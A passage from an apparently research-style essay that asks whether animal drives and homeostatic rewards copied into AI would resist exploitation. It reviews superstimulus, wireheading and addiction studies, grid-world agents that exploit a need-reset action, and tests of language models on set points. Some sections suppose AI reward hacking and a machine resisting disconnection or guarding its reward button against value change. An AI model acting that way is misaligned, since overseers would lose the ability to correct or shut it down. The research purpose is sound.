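Nobody can yet run that test with real drives. Biologists have instead kept the animal the same and changed what it encounters, offering it a red rod in place of a parent's bill, electrical stimulation of its brain, or cocaine when it presses a lever. The results give some idea of how badly evolved drives can fail, and in how many animals.

### Gull chicks and the red rod

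Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red patch near the tip of a parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads to find out which features mattered. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the end, which didn't look like a head. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck described the rod in 1950.

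Tinbergen also reported that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, but in his original 1948 data they pecked more at a black patch. He attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the data without repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested his explanation with replicas of his models and found that it was correct. Chicks that saw the red patch more often than the others lost interest in it, but when every model appeared equally often, they preferred red. This loss of interest with repetition gives an animal some protection from a stimulus that is always available.

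The replication tested patches on a bill but did not test the rod. Ross-Smith (2009) tested rods on a closely related species in her doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Her chicks hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. In three experiments of 22 to 31 chicks each, she counted pecks over 30 seconds at the rod, an ordinary cardboard head and some other models.

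| Other models in the experiment | Pecks at ordinary head | Pecks at red rod |
|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 17.1 | 21.7 |
| Heads with one feature of the rod | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Heads with three features of the rod | 20.1 | 22.0 |

The chicks pecked at the rod about equally often in each experiment, but they pecked at the ordinary head anywhere from half as often to almost as often. In the last experiment the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models had made those chicks more willing to peck at anything. A superstimulus can therefore seem much stronger or weaker depending on what else the animal has just seen.

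The rod's appeal also had limits. When Ross-Smith varied its thickness, chicks pecked most at rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres, about 18.6 times in 30 seconds, compared with 13.3 times at a 1-millimetre rod and 15.7 at a 12-millimetre one. Someone designing the most attractive rod would leave the natural range but soon reach a best thickness, beyond which a thicker rod would draw fewer pecks.

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argues that chicks are open to this mistake because no parent had a bill like a striped rod. Chicks that would have preferred one were therefore at no disadvantage, and selection did not remove the preference. If this is right, superstimuli should be common, because any drive will respond somehow to things outside the range present while it evolved, and some of those responses will be too strong.

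Tinbergen and Perdeck thought instead that the rod resembled the parent's bill as a chick sees it from below, with the red patch stretched into a thin line. Ross-Smith tested this with her model of a head seen from below, which drew only 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary side view. She found more support for the idea that the rod resembles food. Gulls feed their young chicks mainly soft prey such as worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish and ringed, and her chicks tended to choose food with those features. She couldn't rule out that the response was an accident of the chicks' nervous system. But if the food explanation is correct, the chicks were partly following a useful preference for worms.

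A few wasted pecks also do a chick very little harm, whereas raising a cuckoo does its foster parents far more. Ross-Smith describes the usual account, in which the cuckoo chick's big, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do, though she notes that not all the evidence supports it. Here the stronger stimulus comes from another animal that gains from the mistake, as a food company does.

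Among gull chicks that had spent some time with their parents, the lighter and presumably younger ones responded well to flat cardboard heads, while heavier chicks pecked less at the cardboard and more at realistic heads. The heavier chicks' begging drive had probably not changed, but they had learned what a parent looks like. This is a small piece of evidence that a better-informed animal is harder to fool. But it concerns crude imitations, and the heavier chicks might still have preferred the rod.

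### Pressing a lever for brain stimulation

A red rod acts on the chick through its eyes, but in 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner showed that experimenters could bypass the senses by placing an electrode in a rat's brain and letting the rat switch on the current. The neuroscientist David Redish notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that people and other animals will work for such stimulation, even to the point of avoiding many other rewards. The sites that people stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant.

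Some of the effective sites are involved in ordinary drives such as hunger. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), researchers placed electrodes in a region where stimulation can make rats eat. Every rat that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. Hunger normally makes an animal look for food, but depriving these rats of food often also made them press much more for the current, which didn't feed them.

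In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press one bar for food and another for brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during limited periods, and some spent so much of that time on stimulation that they starved. This was a failure by any standard, since death ended both their chance to reproduce and their access to stimulation. But the restriction was part of the cause, because a rat with constant access to food could have pressed for stimulation most of the day and still eaten enough to live.

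Eating also produces satiety, which stimulation may not. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) gave mice a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so that pressing a lever switched the neurons on with a laser. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice didn't. They did press faster or slower when the researchers changed the number of presses required per stimulation, which suggests that they were trying to maintain a certain rate of stimulation.

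This is the best evidence that wireheading can override drives an animal needs to survive. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of cleverness, because the rat only had to press a lever. A more capable animal might have understood that starving would end the stimulation, which would have given it good reason to eat first. It would also have had reason to protect the electrode, the power supply and its access to both. A machine in the same position might harm itself less than the rats did but be much more dangerous to anyone who tried to disconnect it.

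### A dopamine signal that learning cannot cancel

Addictive drugs give animals a chemical version of the same access. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, used the equations of reinforcement learning to show how this could gradually distort what an animal values. He started from the theory that short bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error. With an ordinary reward the error shrinks to zero as the animal learns what to expect, and learning stops. Cocaine and many other drugs raise dopamine directly or indirectly, however well the animal predicted the dose. Redish therefore added a drug term, *D*, which learning can't remove. In a slightly simplified form,

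prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation + *D*

and if the result is less than *D*, the error is set to *D*.

Suppose that a food and a drug each give a reward of 1, that nothing of value follows either, and that the drug adds a *D* of 0.025. Redish used these numbers for the drug in one of his simulations. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.25, as for the monkey and the fruit. The first taste of the food produces an error of 1 and raises its value to 0.25. The second produces an error of 0.75 and raises the value to about 0.44. The drug's first error is almost the same, at 1.025. But once the drug's value passes 1, its error stays at 0.025, and every further dose raises its value by 0.00625.

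| Times taken | Value of food | Value of drug | Chance of choosing the drug over a reward worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 173 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 57% |
| 333 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 67% |

The last column assumes that the learner chooses in proportion to value, as in Redish's model. By the end, it usually chooses the drug over an alternative whose true value is 50% higher, though it can still choose the alternative if that is large enough. Redish thinks this may explain why vouchers help some cocaine users stop, but help less after long use. In his simulations, raising the price reduced drug use less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

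He didn't believe the value would really rise forever, because the body adapts to drugs. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated learner behaved much the same way.

Some of the model's predictions have held up better than others, as Redish described in his 2021 chapter. Researchers found the two predicted surges of dopamine, one at the cue for a drug and one at the drug itself, though in different parts of a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. In another experiment, rats learned that two levers gave the same dose of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicted that the remaining lever would keep gaining value, because each dose still brought extra dopamine, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this prediction.

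A third prediction concerned blocking. If a light already predicts food and a tone is then added to the light, an animal learns little about the tone because the food is no longer a surprise. In the model, a drug always produces an error, so the animal should learn about the tone anyway. The first test, with cocaine, contradicted this prediction because rats showed ordinary blocking. In a later test with nicotine, most rats again showed blocking, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food. Redish takes this as a sign that the model describes a vulnerable minority.

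Learning doesn't protect those animals, because the signal they learn from is faulty. A faster learner would go wrong sooner. Doubling the learning rate to 0.5 would make each dose add 0.0125 to the drug's value instead of 0.00625. But learning rate is only one part of a learner's capability, and this learner cannot detect that its values have become unreliable.

People sometimes notice that a drive has gone wrong. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people can do little to affect their dopamine system directly, but argue that they may still be able to control how it affects their actions, just as people can choose how to respond to what they see without choosing what they see. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* goes further and criticises models like Redish's for treating addiction as little more than the product of hijacked prediction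 errors.

### Sweet water against cocaine

For many years, researchers measured the attraction of drugs mainly by giving an animal a lever for the drug and nothing else worth doing. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers, one for an injection of cocaine and the other for 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats sampled both levers twice and then made eight choices. The sweet water was preferred by 94% of the rats tested. In the main group of 43, the preference was reliable by the second day, though these rats still chose cocaine about 16% of the time.

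Lenoir and colleagues tried hard to reverse the result. They raised the dose to six times the original, half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, and they increased the number of presses required for either reward from two to eight. None of these changes led the rats to prefer cocaine, and neither did experience with the drug. Eleven rats had cocaine freely available for six hours a day for three weeks, and their daily intake rose from about 7 milligrams to 26, but they too came to prefer sweet water within days.

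Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is itself a superstimulus. If so, the rats chose one superstimulus over another, which makes the result less reassuring. They preferred ordinary sugar water to cocaine just as much. Still, the sweet water did them far less harm than the cocaine would have, so their drives usually led them to the safer reward when both were on offer.

The same laboratory then found that how much a rat seems to want cocaine depends on how the experimenter measures it. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) offered 29 rats cocaine and sweet water separately, requiring three more lever presses each time a rat earned the reward. The rats worked twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water before giving up. But when the same rats could choose between the two, only five preferred cocaine.

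Cantin and colleagues suspected that cocaine, a stimulant, was making the rats press more. When they added a ten-minute wait after each reward, enough for the effect to wear off, the rats worked about equally hard for cocaine and sweet water but still chose the sweet water. A typical rat became indifferent only when the sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. Redish offers another possible explanation, that repeated pressing relies on habit while a direct choice relies on planning, and cocaine has a different value in each system.

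The choice of method probably also explains some conflicting claims about sugar, because rats that press a lever hardest for one reward may choose a different one when offered both. The review *Sugar addiction* concludes that rodents seem less strongly motivated to get sugar than cocaine or heroin, and much of its evidence comes from how often animals press a lever.

Liking something sweet is also different from eating too much of it. Lenoir and colleagues connect their findings with obesity, but their rats had 20 seconds to drink a calorie-free liquid, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would overeat. People may overeat because a food tastes better than anything their ancestors had, doesn't make them feel full, or is cheap and always at hand. A preference test can detect only the first cause. To separate the three, researchers would have to let people eat freely from diets that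 differ in one respect at a time and measure how much they ate.

### Company against drugs

Rats will also give up drugs for company. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes a procedure in which Shaham and colleagues housed rats in pairs, then trained one rat from each pair to work for a drug and for time with its partner. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper on addiction treatment, summarises a study of this kind by Venniro and colleagues, in which every rat chose company over the drug except when the company came after a long delay or brought a punishment.

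The effect can wear off. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice that had learned to prefer a compartment where they received cocaine lost that preference after four 15-minute sessions with another mouse elsewhere, but four more sessions with cocaine overcame the protection. The companions' drug history also matters. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on drug use, reports that rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

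This is among the more encouraging evidence for transfer, because designers would want to copy the drive for company. However, in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, researchers identified neurons that became active when a rat met young rats, then let the animals switch those neurons on themselves, which the rats worked to do. This is less encouraging, because it means an animal will seek a social drive's signal for its own sake, even with no companion present, if someone provides the means.

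### The minority that carries on

Most animals give up a drug for something better or stop when it becomes harder to get, but some don't. Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of their own choice experiments and found that fewer than 15% of rats preferred cocaine, even among those with the heaviest past use. The rats that preferred cocaine chose it even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. Redish describes other work in which the rats that chose cocaine over a sweet drink were also the ones that would cross an electrified floor to get cocaine.

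Mice show a similar split in how they respond to punishment. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with a laser. For three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock. Some mice soon stopped and others carried on. When the researchers kept raising the number of pokes needed for each stimulation, both groups gave up at about the same point. But the groups had differed in how often they poked and stimulated themselves, and the researchers suggest that this history may have influenced how they responded to punishment. Greater pain tolerance seems a less likely explanation. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reports a comparable split among mice taking cocaine, and earlier tests by the same researchers had found no difference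 in pain sensitivity between the mice that persisted and those that gave up. The paper reports that a particular set of brain connections had strengthened only in the mice that persisted.

Redish says that the share of laboratory animals that lose control is similar to the share of human drug users who become addicted. The comparison is loose because the share of people depends on the drug, how much of it they take, how easily they can get it and what else their lives offer. Cantin and colleagues point out that scientists have long suspected that most people are resilient but have struggled to prove it, because researchers can't control how much of a drug people have had. They can control this in rats, but the results may not hold for people. Laboratory experiments also have their own bias. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* notes that most of them let an animal choose only between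 taking a drug and not taking it.

If only a minority of animals fail badly, an average is a poor guide to what a copy would do. If a designer copied reward circuits into one machine and ran thousands of instances of it, the instances might nearly all resist or nearly all give in, depending on which details the designer happened to copy. The designer wouldn't get a population in which 15% were vulnerable.

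### When the chooser changes

Nearly all these experiments vary the stimulus or the animal's access to it, without changing how capable the animal is. The critics' main claim is about the effect of that capability. A few findings bear on this claim more directly because they compare better and worse planning under the same drives.

Redish describes a standard test for habit in which a rat presses a lever for cheese. Experimenters make the cheese unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. A rat that plans will stop pressing, because it expects the lever to produce cheese and no longer wants any. A rat that acts from habit keeps pressing, because it has learned only that pressing is good. Rats tend to plan when a task is new and to rely on habit after long practice, and damage to particular brain areas can change which they do. Planning helps here, but only because the nausea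 has already changed what the rat wants. The test doesn't show that a planner would refuse cheese that still tasted good but harmed it years later.

Planning can serve an addiction too. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not following a well-practised routine, although many theories treat addiction as a shift from planning to habit. He also lists several causes of addiction, and greater ability would affect them differently. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive would be cured by knowing more. Someone who acts from habit might be helped by planning more. Someone whose brain has learned too high a value for a drug might just become better at getting it.

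Another route to addiction is to care too little about the future. People and animals tend to discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A common formula is

present value = reward ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

where a larger *k* means more impatience. Let *k* be 0.2 per day, and suppose a person can have a pleasure worth 5 today or a benefit worth 10 in ten days. The benefit is now worth 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so the person takes the pleasure. Twenty days earlier the same person would have valued the pleasure at 1 and the benefit at about 1.4, and would have planned to wait. With a *k* of 0.05 the benefit is worth about 6.7 on the day itself, and the person does wait. Neither reward has changed, only how much the person cares about later ones.

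Redish reports that addicts discount the future unusually fast and that discounting rates help to predict who will relapse. This doesn't by itself show that foresight protects people, because heavy drug use might cause the impatience. There is better evidence that imagining specific future events in detail makes people discount less, and in recent studies it also reduced drug use. Of all the findings here, this one comes closest to improving the planner while leaving the drives alone, and it favours the defenders of transfer. Redish adds that nobody yet knows whether the exercise reduces drug use by changing discounting or by giving more control to the part of the brain that plans.

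People offer a broader natural comparison, since they have much the same drives but differ in how well they reason. If stronger optimizers suffered more from their drives, one might expect the most able people to have more trouble with drugs and food, other things being equal. But able people also tend to have more schooling and better-paid jobs, which affect what they eat, which drugs they encounter, how easily they can pay for them and what they would lose by becoming addicted. Their parents often differ in the same ways. Studies that test children and follow them into adulthood can rule out the possibility that drugs lowered the test scores, but they can't completely remove these other differences.

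Even a perfect comparison of people who differ in ability would cover only a narrow range of ability. The most able person in such a study is far closer to the least able than to the machines that worry the critics. Both can also buy the same sweets, and neither can make a new superstimulus alone or rewire their own reward circuits. Such studies could show whether people who reason better cope better with the temptations around them, but not what people would do if they could invent much stronger ones.

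## Whether satiety and competing drives limit the damage

A hungry person enjoys the first slice of pizza more than the fifth and may find the ninth disgusting. Arguments about runaway optimization usually involve a score that can always go higher, like a count of paperclips. If human drives instead switch off once satisfied and compete with one another until then, a stronger optimizer may gain little by pushing any of them to an extreme.

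### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into equations. Temperature, water, blood sugar and other quantities in the body each have a set point, or ideal level. The further they are from their set points, the greater the animal's overall need, *D*. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that need:

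reward = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose hunger is the only drive, and *D* is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal is 4 units of energy below its set point, and each meal supplies 2. The first meal cuts *D* from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. The second cuts it from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. A third would take the animal 2 units past its set point and raise *D* back to 4, so its reward would be −4.

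When hunger returns, *D* rises and the animal receives a negative reward, so it can't gain net reward by starving itself and then eating. The rule resembles the cyclist's harmless bonus in this respect.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its needs over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the animal's needs at the start and end, so a month of starvation would not reduce the total if it ended with a good meal. Their equations imply that each step spent with a need of *D* reduces the total by roughly (1 − γ) × *D*, where γ is the discount factor. If *D* is 10, the reduction is 1 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.01 when γ is 0.999. A very far-sighted machine with another source of reward might therefore neglect its needs for long periods to get slightly more of that other reward. Designers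 could prevent this by penalising the need itself at every step, instead of rewarding its reduction.

Some evidence from neuroscience supports the theory. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the theory can explain how dopamine responses to salt vary with an animal's need for salt.

### When taste overrides satiety

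Digestion is slow, so an animal can't wait to find out how much a mouthful has reduced its hunger. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates this from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. But how soon the animals stopped depended on the total amount of water from either route. Reward and satiety therefore have different inputs, and one can be supplied without the other. Saccharin, for example, supplies reward without satiety. Keramati and Gutkin warn that their proof holds only if the brain's estimates are right on average.

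To explain overeating, they add a bonus, *T*, for very tasty food, which the animal receives however full it is. When *D* is a square, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T* ÷ (2 × nourishment per portion). If *T* is 12 and a meal still supplies 2 units, the set point effectively rises by 3. The third meal now earns 8 instead of −4, the fourth earns nothing, and the fifth earns −8, so the animal overeats but still stops.

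How far it overshoots depends on the food. If each portion supplied only half a unit, the same bonus would raise the effective set point by 12. A portion with no nourishment would earn 12 in reward every time, without limit. A strong optimizer that wanted reward would look for food with the most taste and the least effect on satiety. Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the bonus to fit what biologists know about overeating, but they didn't measure its size in people. Still, a set point can't restrain a drive when the satiety signal never arrives, as with the mice that kept stimulating their own dopamine neurons.

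### Drives that never quite fill

The paperclip argument made by Mineault and colleagues relies partly on drives that weaken as the agent satisfies them, but by their own account, the reward from food never saturates completely, since the body can store the surplus as fat. Water, by contrast, stops being rewarding once a person is no longer thirsty, perhaps because the body can't store much of it. Mineault and colleagues also report other researchers' speculation that the brain handles money through the same pathways as food.

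A machine could store almost any amount of electricity, money and computer chips. If designers copied the human reward for food and connected it to electricity, they would be copying a drive that doesn't fully switch off.

Shrinking the reward for each additional unit is not enough either. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a set of tests for language models, uses a reward equal to the base-1.01 logarithm of an agent's total holdings. An agent that goes from 100 units to 110 earns about 9.6, while going from 1,000 to 1,010 earns only 1. But every doubling earns about 70, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1 million to 2 million. Most people would eventually find the next doubling too much work, but a system that could double its holdings every year would have as much reason to do so in the twentieth year as in the first.

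The invented animal with a taste for sweetness illustrates how much a limit on a drive can help. Sweetness is good for the animal up to a level of 10 and increasingly bad beyond that, and foods in its new world go up to 20. The table gives the animal's average fitness with three versions of the drive.

| Foods compared | Reward keeps rising | Reward stops rising at 10 | Reward peaks at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
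| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 10 | −6.4 | 0.01 | 8.64 |
| 100 | −9.6 | 0.00 | 9.85 |

If the reward stops rising at 10, all the foods above 10 seem equally good, and a very strong searcher picks one of them at random. These foods have an average sweetness of 15, so the animal's fitness averages 30 − 2 × 15, or 0, instead of approaching −10 as it does with the original drive. The cap prevents the worst outcome, but the animal would still be better off eating whatever it came across. Better search helps the animal only with the drive that peaks at 10.

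The cap also doesn't counteract other influences on the choice. If the sweetest foods were slightly cheaper, or a company advertised them, the animal would be back near −10.

A set point must also be in the right place. If the reward peaked at 12, a strong searcher would end up with a fitness of 6. With a peak at 15, the searcher would do no better than with the cap, and with a peak at 20, it would do as badly as with the original drive. Evolution had a very long time to adjust human set points, but it adjusted them for human bodies and ancestral foods. Nobody knows the right set point for a machine's wish for company, or whether it should have one.

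### Balancing several needs

Animals also have to satisfy several drives at once. In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador argues that animals excel at balancing feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, whereas AI systems typically optimize a single goal, which can lead to alignment problems. He adds that nobody fully understands how animals do this, partly because researchers haven't yet stated the problem clearly.

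Designers often combine goals by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up, which makes the result very sensitive to the weights. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of both food and rest and has 10 units of effort to divide between them. If each unit of food counts for 1.1 and each unit of rest for 1, its best choice is to spend all 10 on food. If it instead minimises the weighted sum of the squared shortages, it spends about 5.2 units on food and 4.8 on rest, so the small difference in weights has only a small effect. This partly answers Neth's concern that a proxy may include the right features with the wrong weights, though it doesn't help with features that the proxy leaves out.

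Keramati and Gutkin go further and make each need affect the reward for satisfying the others. They raise each distance to a power *n*, add the results, and take the *m*th root, with *n* greater than *m* and both greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, an animal that is only hungry, by 4 units, still has a *D* of 16 and gets 12 from its first meal. If it is also 6 units short of water, the meal lowers *D* only from about 39.4 to 36.2, a reward of about 3.2. They cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

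*D* is a single number, so the earlier argument that a capable planner could treat a whole set of drives as one proxy applies here. But *D* is lowest when every need is met, so minimizing it wouldn't lead the planner to sacrifice one need for another. The planner could still do harm by making its drives register unmet needs as met.

Researchers have proposed other ways to keep competing drives in balance. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving quantities such as energy and heat a preferred range, so that success at a task could not make up for severe internal damage. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) simulated agents whose needs kept growing, so that an agent that stayed beside one resource ran short of the others. The agents benefited from a learner with separate modules.

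### Tests on artificial agents

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a limited reward resists exploitation. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which it earned up to 1 point. It also earned reward by relieving three artificial needs, for new views, grasping things and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so *D*, the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. Metoyer proves that no behaviour can earn more than this starting value from the needs.

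He then gave the agent an extra action that reset all its needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In another task, involving a locked room, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it.

The limit on the reward worked as proved, but it didn't keep agents from failing the task. The agents that failed the first task collected about 0.7 points, almost all of it from keeping their needs low. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could have earned more than twice as much by resetting its needs once or twice and then going to the goal. The agents never learned to do this and kept behaving almost at random. A better learner would presumably have found the better plan, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that stronger optimizers would do worse. It does show that a designer can't assume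 an exploit is harmless because it yields little reward.

Penalizing the agent 0.01 for each reset of its needs raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 20 to 3, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep resetting their needs at the higher penalty. The needs were useful as long as the agent couldn't reset them, since all 20 runs succeeded with them and only 11 without them.

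When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents learned a different bad habit. They kept picking up and dropping the key to relieve the need to grasp, even though this lost them reward overall. None did so when the needs grew about five times more slowly, and none kept up the habit in the locked-room task. Apparently, a need that returns too fast can trap a weak learner in a loop that a good planner would avoid.

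Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can stay near a set point when given the rules. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, each lasting 100 steps, and ran each model 10 times. In one task, the model chose how much to consume at each step while random changes lowered its level by about 1 unit on average. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. If the level went more than 10 units above or below the target, it lost 10 points for every unit away from the target. A model that consumed 10 units at every step would be about 180 units over the target after 20 steps, and would lose about 1,800 points on that step while earning 10.

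Some runs went well throughout, and many went well for tens of steps before the model began repeating its earlier actions, neglecting one of two goals, or consuming more and more despite the penalties. The models could wait and do nothing when they had one level to maintain, but struggled to when they had two, even though the levels were independent. In a forum discussion of the results, Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the level could belong to somebody else, so the same mistake might lead a system to overfeed a person.

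The models lost points through these failures, even though the failures look like runaway optimization. They were small models from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns partly by reading the logs. The models received their rewards as text and didn't train on them, so the tests provide little evidence about a learner with homeostatic drives of its own. They are better evidence that an AI system can describe a limit correctly and still ignore it.

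### Making a set point certain

A set point limits how much of something an agent wants, but not how sure it wants to be of having it. Suppose a machine wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. After putting them there, it could count them again, hire guards, or build a fortress around the bin. Each precaution makes it slightly more likely that the number is and will remain 100, and a powerful machine could take many.

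Homeostatic animals prepare for trouble. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received alcohol after a signal each day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days they learned to counteract the drop in advance. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. In a simulation, Keramati and Gutkin's model also chose a steady food supply over a risky one with the same average, because it weights large shortages heavily. A far-sighted machine with the same preference might spend decades guarding against shortages.

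How far the machine would go depends on how much effort the precautions take. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power failure that would raise *D* to 10,000, so its expected need is 10. Halving the risk lowers that need by 5, halving it again lowers it by 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The machine stops after six halvings if the effort of each one counts as 0.1 on the same scale, but it never has a reason to stop if precautions take no effort.

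A clever machine could avoid most of the limits that satiety and competing drives impose. It could build a copy of itself that never gets tired, assign the copy to guard duty, and return to its other interests. People do something similar when they hire staff or take a stimulant to get through a dull job, but they can't make tireless copies of themselves.

Supporters of homeostatic goals reply that a machine with a single goal is a poor example. One with many needs would notice if its fortress used up energy or drove away its friends, and it would count that damage even if a copy had caused it. This is a good reply for any harm that one of the machine's drives detects, but taking land from strangers might not make the machine hungry, cold or lonely. Designers could also make the machine ignore risks below some threshold. People often seem to do this, since few build bunkers, but designers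 would have to put the threshold in the right place, like any other set point.

### When nothing is scarce

Competition between drives may depend on an animal always being short of something. The meal was worth only 3.2 to the thirsty animal, but with unlimited water it would be worth 12 again. A machine that made itself rich and safe could remove the shortages that had restrained its other drives.

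In Keramati and Gutkin's model, greater capability would be fairly harmless, because the machine would soon satisfy its hunger. With all its needs close to their set points, it would have little to gain from drastic action, and could finish a task and rest. The danger comes from mixing drives that can be satisfied with drives that can't. Hunger and fear take up much of a poor person's day and leave less time for ambition. A machine that had permanently dealt with both could give all its time to its remaining drives.

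Limited time would also restrain a machine less than it restrains an animal. A deer can't graze and run from a wolf at once, so whichever drive is stronger interrupts the other. A machine that could run many copies of itself might pursue all its drives at the same time. The copies would still need scarce energy and hardware, but the machine could reduce that scarcity by acquiring more of both.

Designers could keep some needs growing so that the machine always had several to attend to, though fast-growing needs produced pointless repetition in Metoyer's experiment. They could also leave out the drives that are never satisfied, if they knew which ones those were. Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity in the body, and they describe social rewards and novelty as a challenge for later work. Designers therefore can't yet use the theory to determine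 whether a person or a machine can ever have enough approval.

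## Whether capable learners pursue reward or the values they learned

Flaws in a drive are most dangerous if the learner looks for whatever earns the most reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks most learners won't. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes what a learner wants but doesn't become what it wants. If he is right, a capable machine with drives copied from humans might not exploit the flaws in those drives, because it would care about friends or food and have little interest in its own reward.

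Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A human reward optimizer would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't deny that reward optimizers could exist, but he doesn't expect training to produce them by default.

### How reward shapes a learner

Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends, thinking it will be fun to see them and the shop is nearby. The first bite produces reward. A process in her brain called credit assignment then identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Her thoughts were about friends and the shop, so she becomes keener on those. If she had gone because she expected pizza to activate her reward circuits, she would have become keener on reward itself. Turner accepts that this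 is one route to wireheading.

His example of a machine is a robot that puts trash in a can, and then a person presses a button that gives it reward. The robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it want to press the button again and care less about trash, which it has learned to care about. On this view, the robot has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope adds that it might still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values.

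A common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that want the goal or red objects just as much as agents that want reward. This is a good argument against the view that reward-seeking is inevitable, but training might still produce it.

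Pope and Turner developed these ideas into shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a "shard" as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, and over time this builds a friendship shard. Other rewards build other shards. Few of them would push the person toward wireheading, because it would do nothing for friends or for most other things the person had come to value.

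ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations where people learned them. For example, someone who decides to be more honest at work may become more honest at home too. A machine that generalised in this way might also learn a very general aim, such as doing whatever gets approval.

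Superstimuli can still be harmful if shard theory is right. A candy bar rewards anyone who eats it, and the reward strengthens whatever led them to eat it. When a shop puts candy beside the till, learners can run into the flaw in their taste for sweetness without looking for it.

### Scoring a plan before its reward arrives

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about brain-like learners in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. His argument depends on the order of events:

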